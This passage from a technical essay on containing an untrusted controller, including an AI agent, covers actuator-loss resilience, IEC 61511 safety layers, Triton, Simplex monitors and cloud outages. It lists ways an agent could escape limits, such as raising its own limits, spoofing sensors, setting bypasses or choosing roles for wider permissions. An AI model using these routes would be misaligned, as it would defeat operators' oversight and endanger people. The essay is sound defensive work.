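Having more actuators than variables is not enough, as dx/dt = 2u + 3w shows with two actuators and one variable. Bouvier and Ornik's full test requires the matrix BBᵀ − CCᵀ to have only positive eigenvalues for every choice of lost actuators that the system has to survive. They limit the total energy of the inputs instead of their strength at each moment, but the test gives the same results in the three cases. The eigenvalues are 9 − 4 = 5 for the system that can recover, 4 − 9 = −5 for the one with the stronger suspect controller, and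 9 and −1 for the two towers.

### How long recovery takes

A plant that recovers too slowly may still suffer damage. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2023), in *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, measure the delay with a ratio called quantitative resilience:

r = the smallest value, over all distances and directions to the target, of (normal time) / (worst-case time).

The normal time is the shortest possible with every actuator working properly. The worst-case time is the shortest possible when the misbehaving controller chooses w to cause the longest delay. An r of 1 means no delay. For dx/dt = 3u + 2w, r is 1/5.

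Computing r directly from its definition means solving four nested optimisation problems. Bouvier and colleagues show that for systems without drift the worst w is constant, which helps reduce the calculation to a linear problem that a computer can solve efficiently. For systems with drift, Bouvier and Ornik can only put upper and lower limits on r.

They test these limits on a model of three adjoining offices. A controller regulates the temperature through a central heating and cooling unit, doors and windows, and heat exchanged with the outside. The rooms start 0.7 to 0.9°C too warm. One evening, a worker overrides the controller by manually opening and closing one room's door and window.

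| | Worker controls one door and window | Someone else controls the central unit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst delay from this starting temperature | 2.6 times normal | 4.7 times normal |
| Guaranteed limit from this starting temperature | 3.8 times normal | 9.3 times normal |
| Guaranteed limit from any starting temperature | 6 times normal | 10 times normal |

In the model, the rooms can take 110.5 seconds to reach the target when the worker interferes, instead of 42.5. Losing the central unit is worse because the unit is slightly stronger than a door and window and affects all three rooms. The guaranteed limits are conservative, but an operator can use them without computing the worst case for every possible starting temperature.

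Counteracting a lost actuator also uses energy. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) and Padmanabhan and Ornik's later work on nonlinear systems measure the extra energy needed to reach a target by a fixed time. They define energy as the squared inputs added up over time. In the water tower with dx/dt = 3u + 2w, suppose the suspect controller holds w at 1 for ten minutes. Holding the water level constant requires u = −2/3, which uses (2/3)² × 10 ≈ 4.4 units. The lost actuator uses another 10 units. A properly working system would use none to hold the same level. On a spacecraft, some of this extra energy comes from a limited supply of fuel.

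### A fighter jet with a lost actuator

Bouvier and Ornik also apply the theory to ADMIRE, a computer model of a fighter jet with ten actuators. The trusted actuators can match the effects of any single lost actuator, except either of the two that steer the engine's thrust. Each of those two turns the jet, either sideways or up and down, more strongly than all the other actuators combined, so no control program could fully compensate for the difference.

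Even if the remaining actuators can match the lost actuator's effects, the jet can't recover from every state. Its linear model has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, and this is true whichever actuator it loses. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the model is accurate only near the flight conditions for which engineers derived it. Bouvier and Ornik therefore ask which nearby states the jet can still reach.

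Suppose the pilot loses control of the right outboard elevon, a movable surface at the back of the wing. In the model, the remaining actuators can still change the jet's roll rate by up to 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees) per second within 0.2 seconds, whatever the elevon does.

The calculation also shows why an analyst should check all the state variables together. If the damage starts the jet rolling at 0.5 radians per second, a plot of roll angle and roll rate suggests that the pilot can return it to its original state within 0.2 seconds, but the full calculation with nine variables does not confirm this.

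### When trouble spreads through a network

The compartments of a plant often affect one another physically. Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik (2023), in *Losing Control of your Network?*, study networks in which each node has its own actuators and one node loses control of some of its own. A deviation in one node also affects its neighbours.

If the faulty node's remaining actuators can cancel the effects of the lost ones, the whole network can recover under fairly simple conditions. For example, it can recover if the trusted inputs at every node can push in every direction and the connections between nodes are too weak to make the network unstable.

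If the faulty node can't cancel the lost inputs, its neighbours can't bring it back to its target either. They affect it only through their own deviations, which shrink as they recover. The remaining aim is to protect the rest of the network, which is possible only if the faulty node tends to settle by itself. Otherwise the lost actuators may drive it ever further from its target, and its effect on the neighbours can grow without limit.

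Bouvier and colleagues give an example with a faulty node and two healthy ones. The faulty node follows the equation

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + u₃ + 2w₃ + 0.3(x₁ + x₂).

Suppose the misbehaving controller sets w₃ to 1 and the trusted side responds with u₃ = −1. If the healthy nodes are at their targets, x₃ settles at 1, where its tendency to return to zero balances the net push. Node 3 then pushes on each healthy node with strength 0.3. Each healthy node has an actuator of strength 2, so it can easily cancel this push and stay at its target. When Bouvier and colleagues simulated the system without one healthy node's actuator, the two healthy nodes could no longer return exactly to their targets, but they stayed close.

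For networks whose healthy nodes have enough actuators, Bouvier and colleagues prove that the healthy part can recover if two inequalities hold:

γ × γ′ ≤ α × α′

γ × z < α′ × b.

Here γ measures how strongly the faulty node affects the healthy nodes, and γ′ measures how strongly they affect it. The healthy nodes settle by themselves at rate α, and the faulty node at rate α′. The part of the lost input that the faulty node can't cancel is measured by z, and the strength of the healthy nodes' actuators by b. The inequality with γ′ prevents deviations from growing as they pass back and forth between the faulty node and the healthy ones. The inequality with b ensures the healthy nodes' actuators are strong enough to cancel the faulty node's effect on them.

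When the remaining actuators are too few for full recovery, a strict version of the first inequality can still help guarantee that deviations stay within a known limit. Bouvier and colleagues test this on a model of a microgrid, a small power network, running separately from the main grid. Its four generators are meant to match a reference voltage. When the controller loses generator 4, that generator's voltage stays off target but within limits. Its neighbour, generator 3, is off target by much less, and generators 1 and 2 are unaffected. The guarantee only just applies, since γγ′ is 0.0399 and αα′ is 0.0401.

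The guarantee does not apply to the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of a power network with ten generators and 29 load points. When the controller loses one generator, γγ′ is about 63,000 and αα′ is 0.0057. The calculated limit on deviations grows exponentially and soon becomes useless, but the deviations stay bounded in the simulation.

Bouvier and colleagues attribute this mismatch to how they summarise the connections. Each point in the 39-bus network has strong links to only a few others, but γ and γ′ each reduce the whole pattern to one number, which greatly overstates the effect. Failing the test therefore does not show that a network is unsafe. But the simulation is weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only the inputs tried.

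### Nonlinear systems and slow reactions

Hájek's proof requires linear equations, but many plants are linear only near their usual operating point. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, 2023) proves one direction of the theorem for a broad class of nonlinear systems. If the leftover authority is enough to reach every target, the trusted side can reach every target despite the lost actuators. Nobody has proved the converse for these systems, so a nonlinear plant that fails the test might still recover.

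They apply the result to a small satellite that circles another one to inspect it. The satellite turns to keep its camera on the target. This also turns its thrusters, which makes the equations nonlinear. Each of its five thrusters can push in only one direction.

The satellite can lose control of thruster 4 and still complete its planned path. Two other thrusters can together overpower thruster 4, and another two can replace it if it stays off. The leftover push is more than 800 times what the path requires. If the satellite loses control of any other thruster, it is no longer guaranteed to complete the path. For example, it can fail if thruster 1 just stays off, because no remaining thruster pushes even partly in the same direction.

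The satellite's sensors and thrusters also take time to react. Suppose the suspect controller in the water tower example, where dx/dt = 3u + 2w, fills the tower at full power, with w = 1, and the trusted side holds the level steady with u = −2/3. If w suddenly changes to −1, both controllers are draining the tower, and the level falls at 4 centimetres a minute until the trusted side reacts. In a six-second delay, it drops 0.4 centimetres. The suspect controller can repeat this, so the trusted side can keep the level close to the target but not exactly on it.

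Bouvier and colleagues' controller handles the delay by predicting what the satellite's state will be when each command takes effect. In simulation, the satellite follows its path accurately despite the delay and the lost thruster.

*Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2026) describes a controller that measures only the state of the plant and needs no readings of the lost actuators. It divides the available time into intervals, each half as long as the one before. At the start of each interval, it chooses a constant input that would bring a simplified, drift-free model close to the target by the end. Any error caused by the lost actuators shows up in the next measurement, and the controller then corrects for it.

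They tested this on a simplified ADMIRE jet in nonlinear wind, after it lost control of its canard, a small wing near the nose. The controller stopped the jet's rotation within the planned 20 seconds, using eight intervals and less than half a second of computing time.

However, the proof requires trusted actuators that can push in every direction, and it places strict conditions on the plant and the time allowed. Padmanabhan and Ornik say that real systems may not meet these conditions. Their jet example doesn't, because a quantity that must be below 2 is above 5. The method still worked on the jet, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would.

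The water tower shows what a controller can lose by using this method without readings. During an interval of t minutes, the suspect controller can move the level by 2t centimetres. Correcting this in the next interval, which is half as long, requires a speed of about 4 centimetres a minute, but the trusted side can manage only 3. The trusted side could succeed by measuring the level more often.

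### Reliable limits, sensors and time

All these calculations need a reliable limit on w. An operator should derive it from everything the suspect controller could do, including changes to its own settings. Suppose the pumping agent's software limits its pump to 2 centimetres a minute, but the agent has permission to raise the limit to 4. The equation dx/dt = 3u + 2w then becomes dx/dt = 3u + 4w, and the trusted side can no longer guarantee recovery. A limit built into the hardware, such as the size of the pump's motor, is safer because the agent can't change it with a command.

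The agent must also be unable to tamper with the sensors. If it can make a sensor read w = 1 when w is −1, a trusted controller that relies on that sensor will push in the wrong direction. A separate measurement of the water level would reveal the error, though perhaps only after the level had changed considerably.

Even with good sensors, a plant can pass through a dangerous state while returning to normal. Bouvier and Ornik prove only that the plant can reach its target, and they leave avoiding dangerous states along the way to future work. An operator therefore needs to compare the worst deviation during recovery with the distance to the nearest danger, such as the rim of the tower.

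That distance also determines how much time the operator has when recovery is impossible. Suppose the water is 30 centimetres below the rim and its level follows dx/dt = 2u + 3w. If the suspect controller fills the tower at full power and the trusted side does nothing, the tower overflows in 10 minutes. If the trusted side drains at full power, it overflows in 30 minutes, which gives someone 20 more minutes to reach the pump and cut its power.

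## How do industrial plants keep protection separate from control?

Process plants such as refineries and chemical works have equipment that acts by itself when ordinary control fails, because an operator may not reach a runaway pump in time to cut its power. This equipment protects against an AI controller only if the controller can't disable it.

### The layers of a plant

A fired heater burns gas to heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, spilling the liquid into the flames. Ed Marszal, who has served on the relevant US standards committee since 1994, uses this example in a podcast from his safety consultancy, Kenexis. The heater has several layers of protection:

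| Layer | What it does at the heater |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Keeps flow and flame at their set values, and turns the flame down if the flow drops |
| Alarm | Warns an operator that a tube is too hot |
| Safety instrumented system | Detects low flow and shuts off the gas |
| Mechanical relief | Opens a valve when the pressure gets too high |
| Mitigation | Limits the harm after a leak, for example with water sprays |

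A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver (a computer that determines whether to act) and devices such as shut-off valves. It acts on the process only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A mechanical relief valve has no software, so an AI controller can't command it to stay shut, although dirt can block it.

Shutting off the gas is expensive because the company has to purge the heater before relighting it, which can spoil a batch or force other equipment to restart. Some companies therefore delay the shutdown for as long as the tubes can safely stand the heat. Meanwhile, the ordinary controller turns the flame down to a minimum. This often avoids a shutdown, but anyone who has taken over the ordinary controller can stop it from turning the flame down.

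### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The first edition is IEC (2003), and IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as current.

According to Kenexis, the standard requires the safety system to be independent of ordinary control only as far as the safety system's own reliability demands. The two systems may exchange information and even share a sensor or valve, provided that a failure of ordinary control can't disable a safety function. A shared flow sensor is risky because it might stick at a normal reading. The controller would then let the flow fall, and the safety system would not detect the drop.

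A note in the first edition adds that independence is adequate if neither a failure of the other functions nor "programming access" to their software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. An AI agent that can rewrite the ordinary control program should therefore gain no power over the safety system. The first edition also generally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver.

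Independence also determines how much protection the layers provide together. Suppose the pump that feeds the heater fails once in 10 years. Turning down the flame fails to prevent a burst one time in 10, the operator's response to the alarm also fails one time in 10, and the safety system fails one time in 100. A burst would then occur about once in

10 × 10 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Turning down the flame and sounding the alarm may both depend on the same processor. If that processor fails to act one time in 500, the functions running on it cannot reduce the risk more than 500-fold, no matter how many there are.

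For this reason, the standard lets an analyst credit each protective function in an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The analyst may count two such functions if the trouble starts outside the control system, as when a pump fails, but only one if the control system caused it. Marszal reports that detailed calculations support the limit of two. Two functions that share only a processor can together reduce risk 100-fold, but adding more functions cannot achieve a 1,000-fold reduction.

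These allowances are too generous for an AI agent that runs the whole ordinary control system. Such an agent could deliberately stop the flow, keep the flame high and silence the alarm. An analyst should therefore give the control system no credit and count only the safety system and any mechanical protection. If only the safety system can prevent a burst, about one such attempt in 100 would succeed.

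Separate devices can also fail for the same reason. Dirt in the liquid may block the connections of two different flow sensors, and one switch may bypass several safety functions. A spare controller that takes over when the main one fails isn't independent either, because the two share components and may share an undetected fault. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends different technologies (such as relief valves), separate utilities and physical separation.

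Even a well-separated safety system usually accepts two kinds of command from ordinary control, resets and bypasses. A reset lets the plant restart after a shutdown, and a bypass turns off a safety function so that someone can test or repair it. It is therefore dangerous to let an agent that controls the process also set bypasses, even if it can't change the safety program. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to set a maximum time for each bypass and to provide other protection while it lasts. That edition also made a security risk assessment of the safety system mandatory (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*).

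### Zones and conduits

Another family of standards, IEC 62443, covers the networks that connect a plant's equipment. The International Society of Automation's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* defines a zone as a group of devices and software with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of assets used only for communication, such as the link between two zones.

According to ISA, a company following the risk assessment part of the standard first identifies the system and every point of access to it, then makes an initial risk assessment, and then divides the system into zones and conduits. The company separates business equipment from control equipment, and safety equipment from the rest.

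At the pumping station, the billing computers, the pump controller and a safety system that cuts the pumps' power would belong in three separate zones. A conduit from the safety zone to the control zone could carry readings for the operators. A conduit from the control zone to the safety zone would need much closer inspection, because every command it can carry may extend the closure of an agent in the control zone.

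CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, applies a stricter security principle, zero trust, to such networks. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access, even from a device already inside the network. The guide assumes that an intruder has already got in and recommends dividing networks to limit how far the damage can spread. It also warns that these divisions can fail if someone connects an isolated network to another one, sets up a network wrongly or writes access rules that are too permissive.

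The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller. The pumping agent could then set the pump speed but only read the alarm limits. Where data needs to flow only one way, a company can use a data diode, hardware that physically prevents traffic in the other direction. A firewall can block the same traffic, but anyone who can change its rules can let it through.

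### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, hackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the computer that engineers used to program its safety instrumented system. They installed malware, later named Triton or Trisis, on the safety controllers. The malware could have let them disable the plant's protection, but the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led investigators to the intrusion.

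The plant had dedicated safety controllers, as IEC 61511 recommends, but the intruders could reach them through other parts of the network. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. An intruder who can both create a dangerous condition and stop the safety system from responding holds a minimal dangerous set, even though the two powers involve separate equipment.

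An AI agent told to reduce shutdowns might relax the safety limits that triggered them if it has access to the engineering computer. A company can prevent this by keeping the key switch locked and giving the agent no way to reach the programming tools.

### The Simplex architecture

A safety instrumented system usually makes a plant safe by stopping something. Stopping a refinery is expensive, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an architecture that keeps the system running under a simpler controller. This general approach is called runtime assurance, because engineers check a controller's behaviour during operation instead of proving in advance that it is safe.

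The main controller can be complicated and unverified, such as a neural network. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states. A monitor decides which of them runs the actuators:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the current state and works out every state the system could reach before the next check.
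3. If the verified controller could recover from all of those states, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the monitor gives the actuators to the verified controller.
5. The unverified controller may resume once the system is well inside the safe region.

The US Air Force uses a similar method to keep F-16 fighter jets from hitting the ground. A computer predicts the jet's path and pulls it up at the last moment if the pilot does not. The pilot is the unverified controller here, which illustrates that runtime assurance does not depend on how the main controller makes decisions.

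### Choosing the switching boundary

The boundary can't be the limit of safety itself, because the verified controller needs time and space to recover. Let R be the set of states from which the verified controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command only if

every state reachable before the next check is in R.

Suppose the rim of the water tower is 30 centimetres above the target level and the agent can raise the water by up to 2 centimetres a minute. The monitor checks every minute. The verified controller stops the pumps, which takes 3 minutes, and the water may keep rising at full speed until then. The highest level at which the monitor can leave the agent in charge is

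30 − (2 × 1) − (2 × 3) = 22 centimetres above the target.

If the sensor can be wrong by 1 centimetre, the boundary has to be 21. If the monitor checks only every 5 minutes, the boundary drops to 13, which leaves the agent much less room to store water when electricity is cheap. Faster checks and a faster backup therefore let the agent do more without reducing safety. The tower also needs a second boundary at the low end so that the verified controller can refill it before the town runs short.

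Many systems need a boundary that depends on several measurements together. For example, a trolley moving towards a wall at 4 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres a second every second, needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks every half second and the unverified controller can accelerate the trolley as strongly as the brakes slow it, the trolley could be 2.25 metres closer to the wall and moving at 5 metres a second by the next check. It would then need another 6.25 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to braking when the trolley is less than 8.5 metres from the wall.

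For larger linear systems, engineers often find R with a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the system is from its target and never rises while the verified controller is in charge. A common choice is V = xᵀPx, where x lists the state variables and P is a matrix calculated from the system's equations. The region V ≤ c is an ellipsoid (an oval in two dimensions), and a system that starts inside it stays inside. Engineers choose the largest c for which every state in the region is within the plant's physical limits and the verified controller never needs more force than the actuators can provide. The true safe region may be larger than this ellipsoid, so the monitor sometimes switches earlier than necessary. The monitor can also predict the verified controller's behaviour from the current state during operation, which allows later switching but takes more computing.

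The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the plant, and it covers only the dangers engineers included. An agent that stays inside the boundary can still waste electricity or wear out a pump by starting it too often. The verified controller must also take control of the actuators. If the agent keeps some of them, engineers must compute R assuming the agent uses those actuators in the worst possible way. The monitor, its sensors and the switch must lie outside the agent's closure.

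### Limits on each action and limits on the total

Some designers limit how far a controller can move something in one step, which is simpler than computing a safe region. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.

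If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could use up roughly all of the stabiliser's nose-down travel. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610, and the pilots countered it repeatedly before they lost control. A similar crash followed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

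A limit on the size of each change isn't enough without a limit on the number of changes or their total size. For example, a pumping agent that may raise an alarm limit by only 5 centimetres at a time can still raise it by 30 centimetres in six steps. A fixed maximum for the alarm limit would prevent this.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate at most once each time both show that the nose is too high. The redesign also limits MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

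### AI inside the protective structure

In 2018, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced an early example, a system that directly controlled the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use. It chose the actions that would save the most energy within a set of safety limits. The local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

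Operators could turn off the AI at any time, and the cooling would return to ordinary rules. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some energy savings for safety. DeepMind reported average savings of about 30 percent. The second check was especially useful because it ran at the data centre, while the AI ran in the cloud, so a fault in the AI's own limits would not automatically disable the local ones.

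AI now controls more hazardous processes. Yokogawa's agents at the Fadhili gas plant work through the plant's existing control system, and K-water's models set chemical doses at Hwaseong. According to December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in their business networks, where the language models sometimes use data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers run small models that help keep equipment in a known safe state, which brings AI close to the protective layers.

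The guidance warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can invent false information and may be too unreliable. A language model could still suggest a maintenance schedule or explain an alarm to an operator, but it should not decide whether to shut off the gas to a heater.

The guidance recommends designs in which the plant sends out the data the AI needs, and the AI has no persistent connection back in. This works well for an AI that only gives advice, but an AI that controls pumps has to send commands back, so its link can't be strictly one-way. The company can instead limit the return path to a few settings, such as pump speed, and have a local controller check each value, much as Google's data centres did.

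The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Approving every command would be impractical for a system like DeepMind's, which could issue instructions 288 times a day. Under the guidance, the plant can instead call for human intervention when a measurement crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's reading. The agencies also advise companies to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation, and to be able to fall back on manual operation. All of these recommendations are voluntary.

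People also need access when the normal checks fail. CISA's 2026 guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests emergency accounts that expire quickly and are logged in detail. Such an account may have very broad authority, so its credential must be stored where an operator can reach it in an emergency but the AI agent cannot.

### Is it better to combine control and protection?

Separate systems require more equipment, more training and often two suppliers. Combining them can save money, and a combined system may detect some faults better. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), from a British industry group, compares four designs:

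| Design | What control and protection share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; they have separate networks and programming computers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes a programming computer, but not a logic solver |
| Common | The same logic solver, and sometimes the same processor |

Separate control and protection systems are not automatically independent, because different suppliers can make the same mistake. In an integrated or common design, one supplier can deliberately use different hardware and software for control and protection, and an outside body can certify the result. The association therefore accepts that a common design may sometimes have advantages, but says it may need significant extra technical and organisational measures.

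Security is a stronger reason for separation. The association notes that cyber risks increase with integration and that a common design puts control and protection in the same security zone. Even when the two are in different zones, sharing a programming computer is a challenge. Triton showed how much an intruder can do from a computer that programs the safety controllers. The same people may also design, change and test both systems, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

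Combining protection and control can also make the plant harder to run. Companies change their ordinary control systems much more often than their safety systems. If the two are inseparable, the whole system has to meet the safety standard. Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every change to a set point needs formal approval. Those rules would be especially impractical for an AI controller that adjusts settings every few minutes.

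A plant can get much of the benefit of integration by sharing information without sharing authority. The safety system can send its sensor readings to the AI controller, which can use them to run the process closer to its limits or detect a faulty instrument. Neither use requires permission to change those limits or bypass a safety function.

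## How do cloud operators separate changing a system from running it?

Cloud operators face a similar problem to process plants, because the software that changes a service can also break it. They separate the control plane, which changes how a service is set up, from the data plane, which does the service's daily work.

### Servers that keep running on their last good settings

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out virtual servers, called instances, through its EC2 service. When a customer orders an instance, the EC2 control plane finds a physical machine with enough room, prepares a disk, creates credentials, installs firewall rules and sends the settings to the machine. From then on, the data plane carries the instance's network traffic and reads and writes its disk. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that a control plane usually has more components than a data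 plane, so it is more likely to fail. But most customers care more about keeping their existing servers running than about launching new ones.

AWS designs EC2 for static stability, meaning the service keeps running on its last good settings when the control plane fails. Each physical machine has its own copy of the information it needs to route traffic. During a failure, it doesn't receive new firewall rules or information about new instances, but existing traffic continues to flow.

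Static stability also requires spare capacity. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are far enough apart that one storm or power failure should not affect two of them. Suppose an application needs six servers. Its owner could run two in each of three zones and launch replacements if a zone fails, but launching them requires the control plane, which may be failing too. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide for customers, recommends running three in each zone. If one zone fails, six servers remain, but the owner pays for 50 percent more servers than the application needs.

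AWS's identity system, IAM, has the same division. Its control plane creates users and attaches permissions to them. Each region has its own data plane, which checks every request against what AWS calls "essentially a read-only replica" of those settings. If the control plane fails, existing users can keep working, but an operator may be unable to revoke anyone's permissions.

This separation can keep a service running when its control plane fails. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for websites, once had a control plane failure that an attempted repair made worse. Traffic on its network still flowed normally, so most users would have noticed only if they were changing settings or using the dashboard.

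### Dividing customers into cells

Static stability does not help if a working control plane sends a bad change to every server. A company can limit how many customers a fault reaches by splitting its service into cells, each a complete copy of the service that handles some of the customers and shares no data with the other cells. A simple router sends each request to the right cell. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. The company can confine a bad software update to one cell by updating the cells one at a time.

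With n cells of equal size, a fault in one cell affects 1/n of the customers. But adding cells also adds more things that can fail. The table assumes each cell fails once a year for an hour.

| Cells | Customers affected by a fault in one cell | Cell failures per year | Hours lost per customer per year | Customers within reach of a shared control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
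| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100% |

Each customer loses the same amount of time however many cells there are, but with more cells, no single cell failure stops the service for everyone. AWS expects cells to reduce the total loss too, because engineers can test a small cell to its breaking point and repair it faster. However, the company has to pay for extra infrastructure and specialised tools, and build the router.

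The last column stays at 100 percent because in AWS's basic design, one control plane creates, updates, moves and removes all the cells. To lower that figure, a company has to give each cell its own control plane. Similarly, each zone in Google Cloud's network has its own control plane, which is divided into several parts.

Cells also protect customers less if the cells depend on one another. AWS gives an example with three zones, one of which has a fault that automatic checks can't detect. If every service spreads its requests equally across the zones, a request that needs two services has about a 44 percent chance (2/3 × 2/3) of avoiding the faulty zone, and a request that needs five has about a 13 percent chance. If each service instead calls the next one in the same zone, the chance stays at about 67 percent for any number of services.

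### Why control-plane authority matters more

An agent with access to the data plane of one EC2 instance can ruin the work on that instance, while an agent with full authority over the EC2 control plane can delete every instance in the account. The agent with control-plane authority may also gain further permissions, because launching an instance can generate credentials for a role (a named set of permissions). If the agent can choose the new instance's role and the program it runs, the agent's closure includes the permissions of every role it can choose.

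Control-plane authority is usually more dangerous than data-plane authority because it covers more resources and lets its holder change the rules that limit other controllers. But an agent with only data-plane permissions may still be able to overwrite every record in a database, and some control-plane permissions, such as renaming a server, are fairly harmless.

Some systems are so powerful that they need their own administrators. An administrator of the identity system can usually grant any permission, so an agent in that role would have almost the whole account in its closure. A deployment pipeline, which installs new versions of programs, is nearly as powerful. New code runs with the rights of the program it replaces, so anyone who controls a pipeline serving ten cells can use the rights of the programs in all ten. A backup store also needs its own administrator, as the near loss of PocketOS's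 data showed.

These administrators also need credentials that the main identity system does not control. Otherwise, an administrator of that system could issue a second credential for the backup store and delete the backups. Separate cloud accounts help, and AWS encourages companies to use them for cells. AWS's *Partitions* describes a stronger boundary between the company's commercial, China and US government regions. Each group has an independent identity system, and credentials from one do not work in another.

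### A maintenance job that stopped the network's control plane

On 2 June 2019, automation at Google Cloud disrupted services across several US regions. Google Cloud (2019) traces the outage to a maintenance event at one physical location. The automation listed the jobs it had to stop there, including groups of machines that ran the network's control plane, and those groups also contained control-plane jobs for other locations. Two configuration mistakes made the jobs eligible to be stopped, and a software bug let the automation stop them in several locations at once.

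The network kept running on its last settings for several minutes. Then the routes between some of the affected locations disappeared, and the affected regions lost more than half their network capacity.

Google had several copies of its cluster management software at each location so that no single failure would matter, but there was no boundary between locations to limit the maintenance software, which had authority over every copy.

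Google's repair tools depended partly on the failed network. The event began at 11:45 and engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their tools had to compete for the remaining network capacity, and they did not find the cause until 13:01. Google had backup plans for losing its tools, but these took time, partly because engineers had to travel to secure facilities. Engineers also had to rebuild the control plane's configuration, which had disappeared when its jobs stopped. Full service returned at 16:10.

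Google planned to store the configuration permanently and to make the network run longer without its control plane. It also decided that the cluster management software should reject such maintenance requests "regardless of origin". This restores the missing boundary because the software will reject a request even if the program sending it has another bug.

### A command that cut Facebook's backbone

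In October 2021, a single command disconnected Facebook's data centres around the world. Facebook (2021) explains that the command was supposed to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links the data centres, but it took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook declined to give Communications of the ACM further details about the tool.

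A local safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a DNS server can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its own address to the internet, on the assumption that its connection is faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because users can reach another site. But the whole backbone was down, so the DNS servers at every site stopped advertising their addresses and became unreachable, even though they still worked.

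Facebook's backbone had no internal boundary, so one command could reach all of it. Only the audit tool could block a harmful command, and a single unknown flaw in that tool left the whole backbone exposed. A rule that no command may disconnect more than one region would have limited the damage if something other than the audit tool had enforced it.

The repair tools depended heavily on the systems that had failed. Facebook's normal network access was down, and so was its out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for emergencies. Many internal tools also stopped working without DNS. Engineers had to go to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify.

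Facebook could not safely turn everything back on at once, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden increase could have caused new failures. Its engineers had practised restarting large parts of the system in drills, and they restored the load gradually.

### Three programs that updated the same record

AWS's outage of October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains, one program regularly writes a plan that lists the servers behind DynamoDB's internet address. Three other programs, called Enactors, apply the plans to AWS's DNS service. They run in three different zones so that at least one should always be working. On the night of 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

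1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, although it was now in use.

DynamoDB's regional address then pointed to no servers. The deletion also left all three Enactors unable to apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

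The three Enactors were in separate zones but had the same authority, so each could overwrite the same record and delete a plan that another had just applied. Running several copies of a controller protects against a crash or power cut in one zone, but not against a harmful action that any copy can take.

AWS's repair tools also depended partly on DynamoDB. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes but had to repair important internal tools before making further progress. Some customers couldn't sign in to the management console, and customers couldn't open support cases. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but another program then sent it invalid account data, which locked out legitimate users.

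Thanks to static stability, EC2 instances that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But customers could not launch new ones until some time after DynamoDB recovered. EC2's management software had to renew its connection to a huge number of physical machines, and its attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted some of the management machines. EC2 did not fully recover until the following afternoon.

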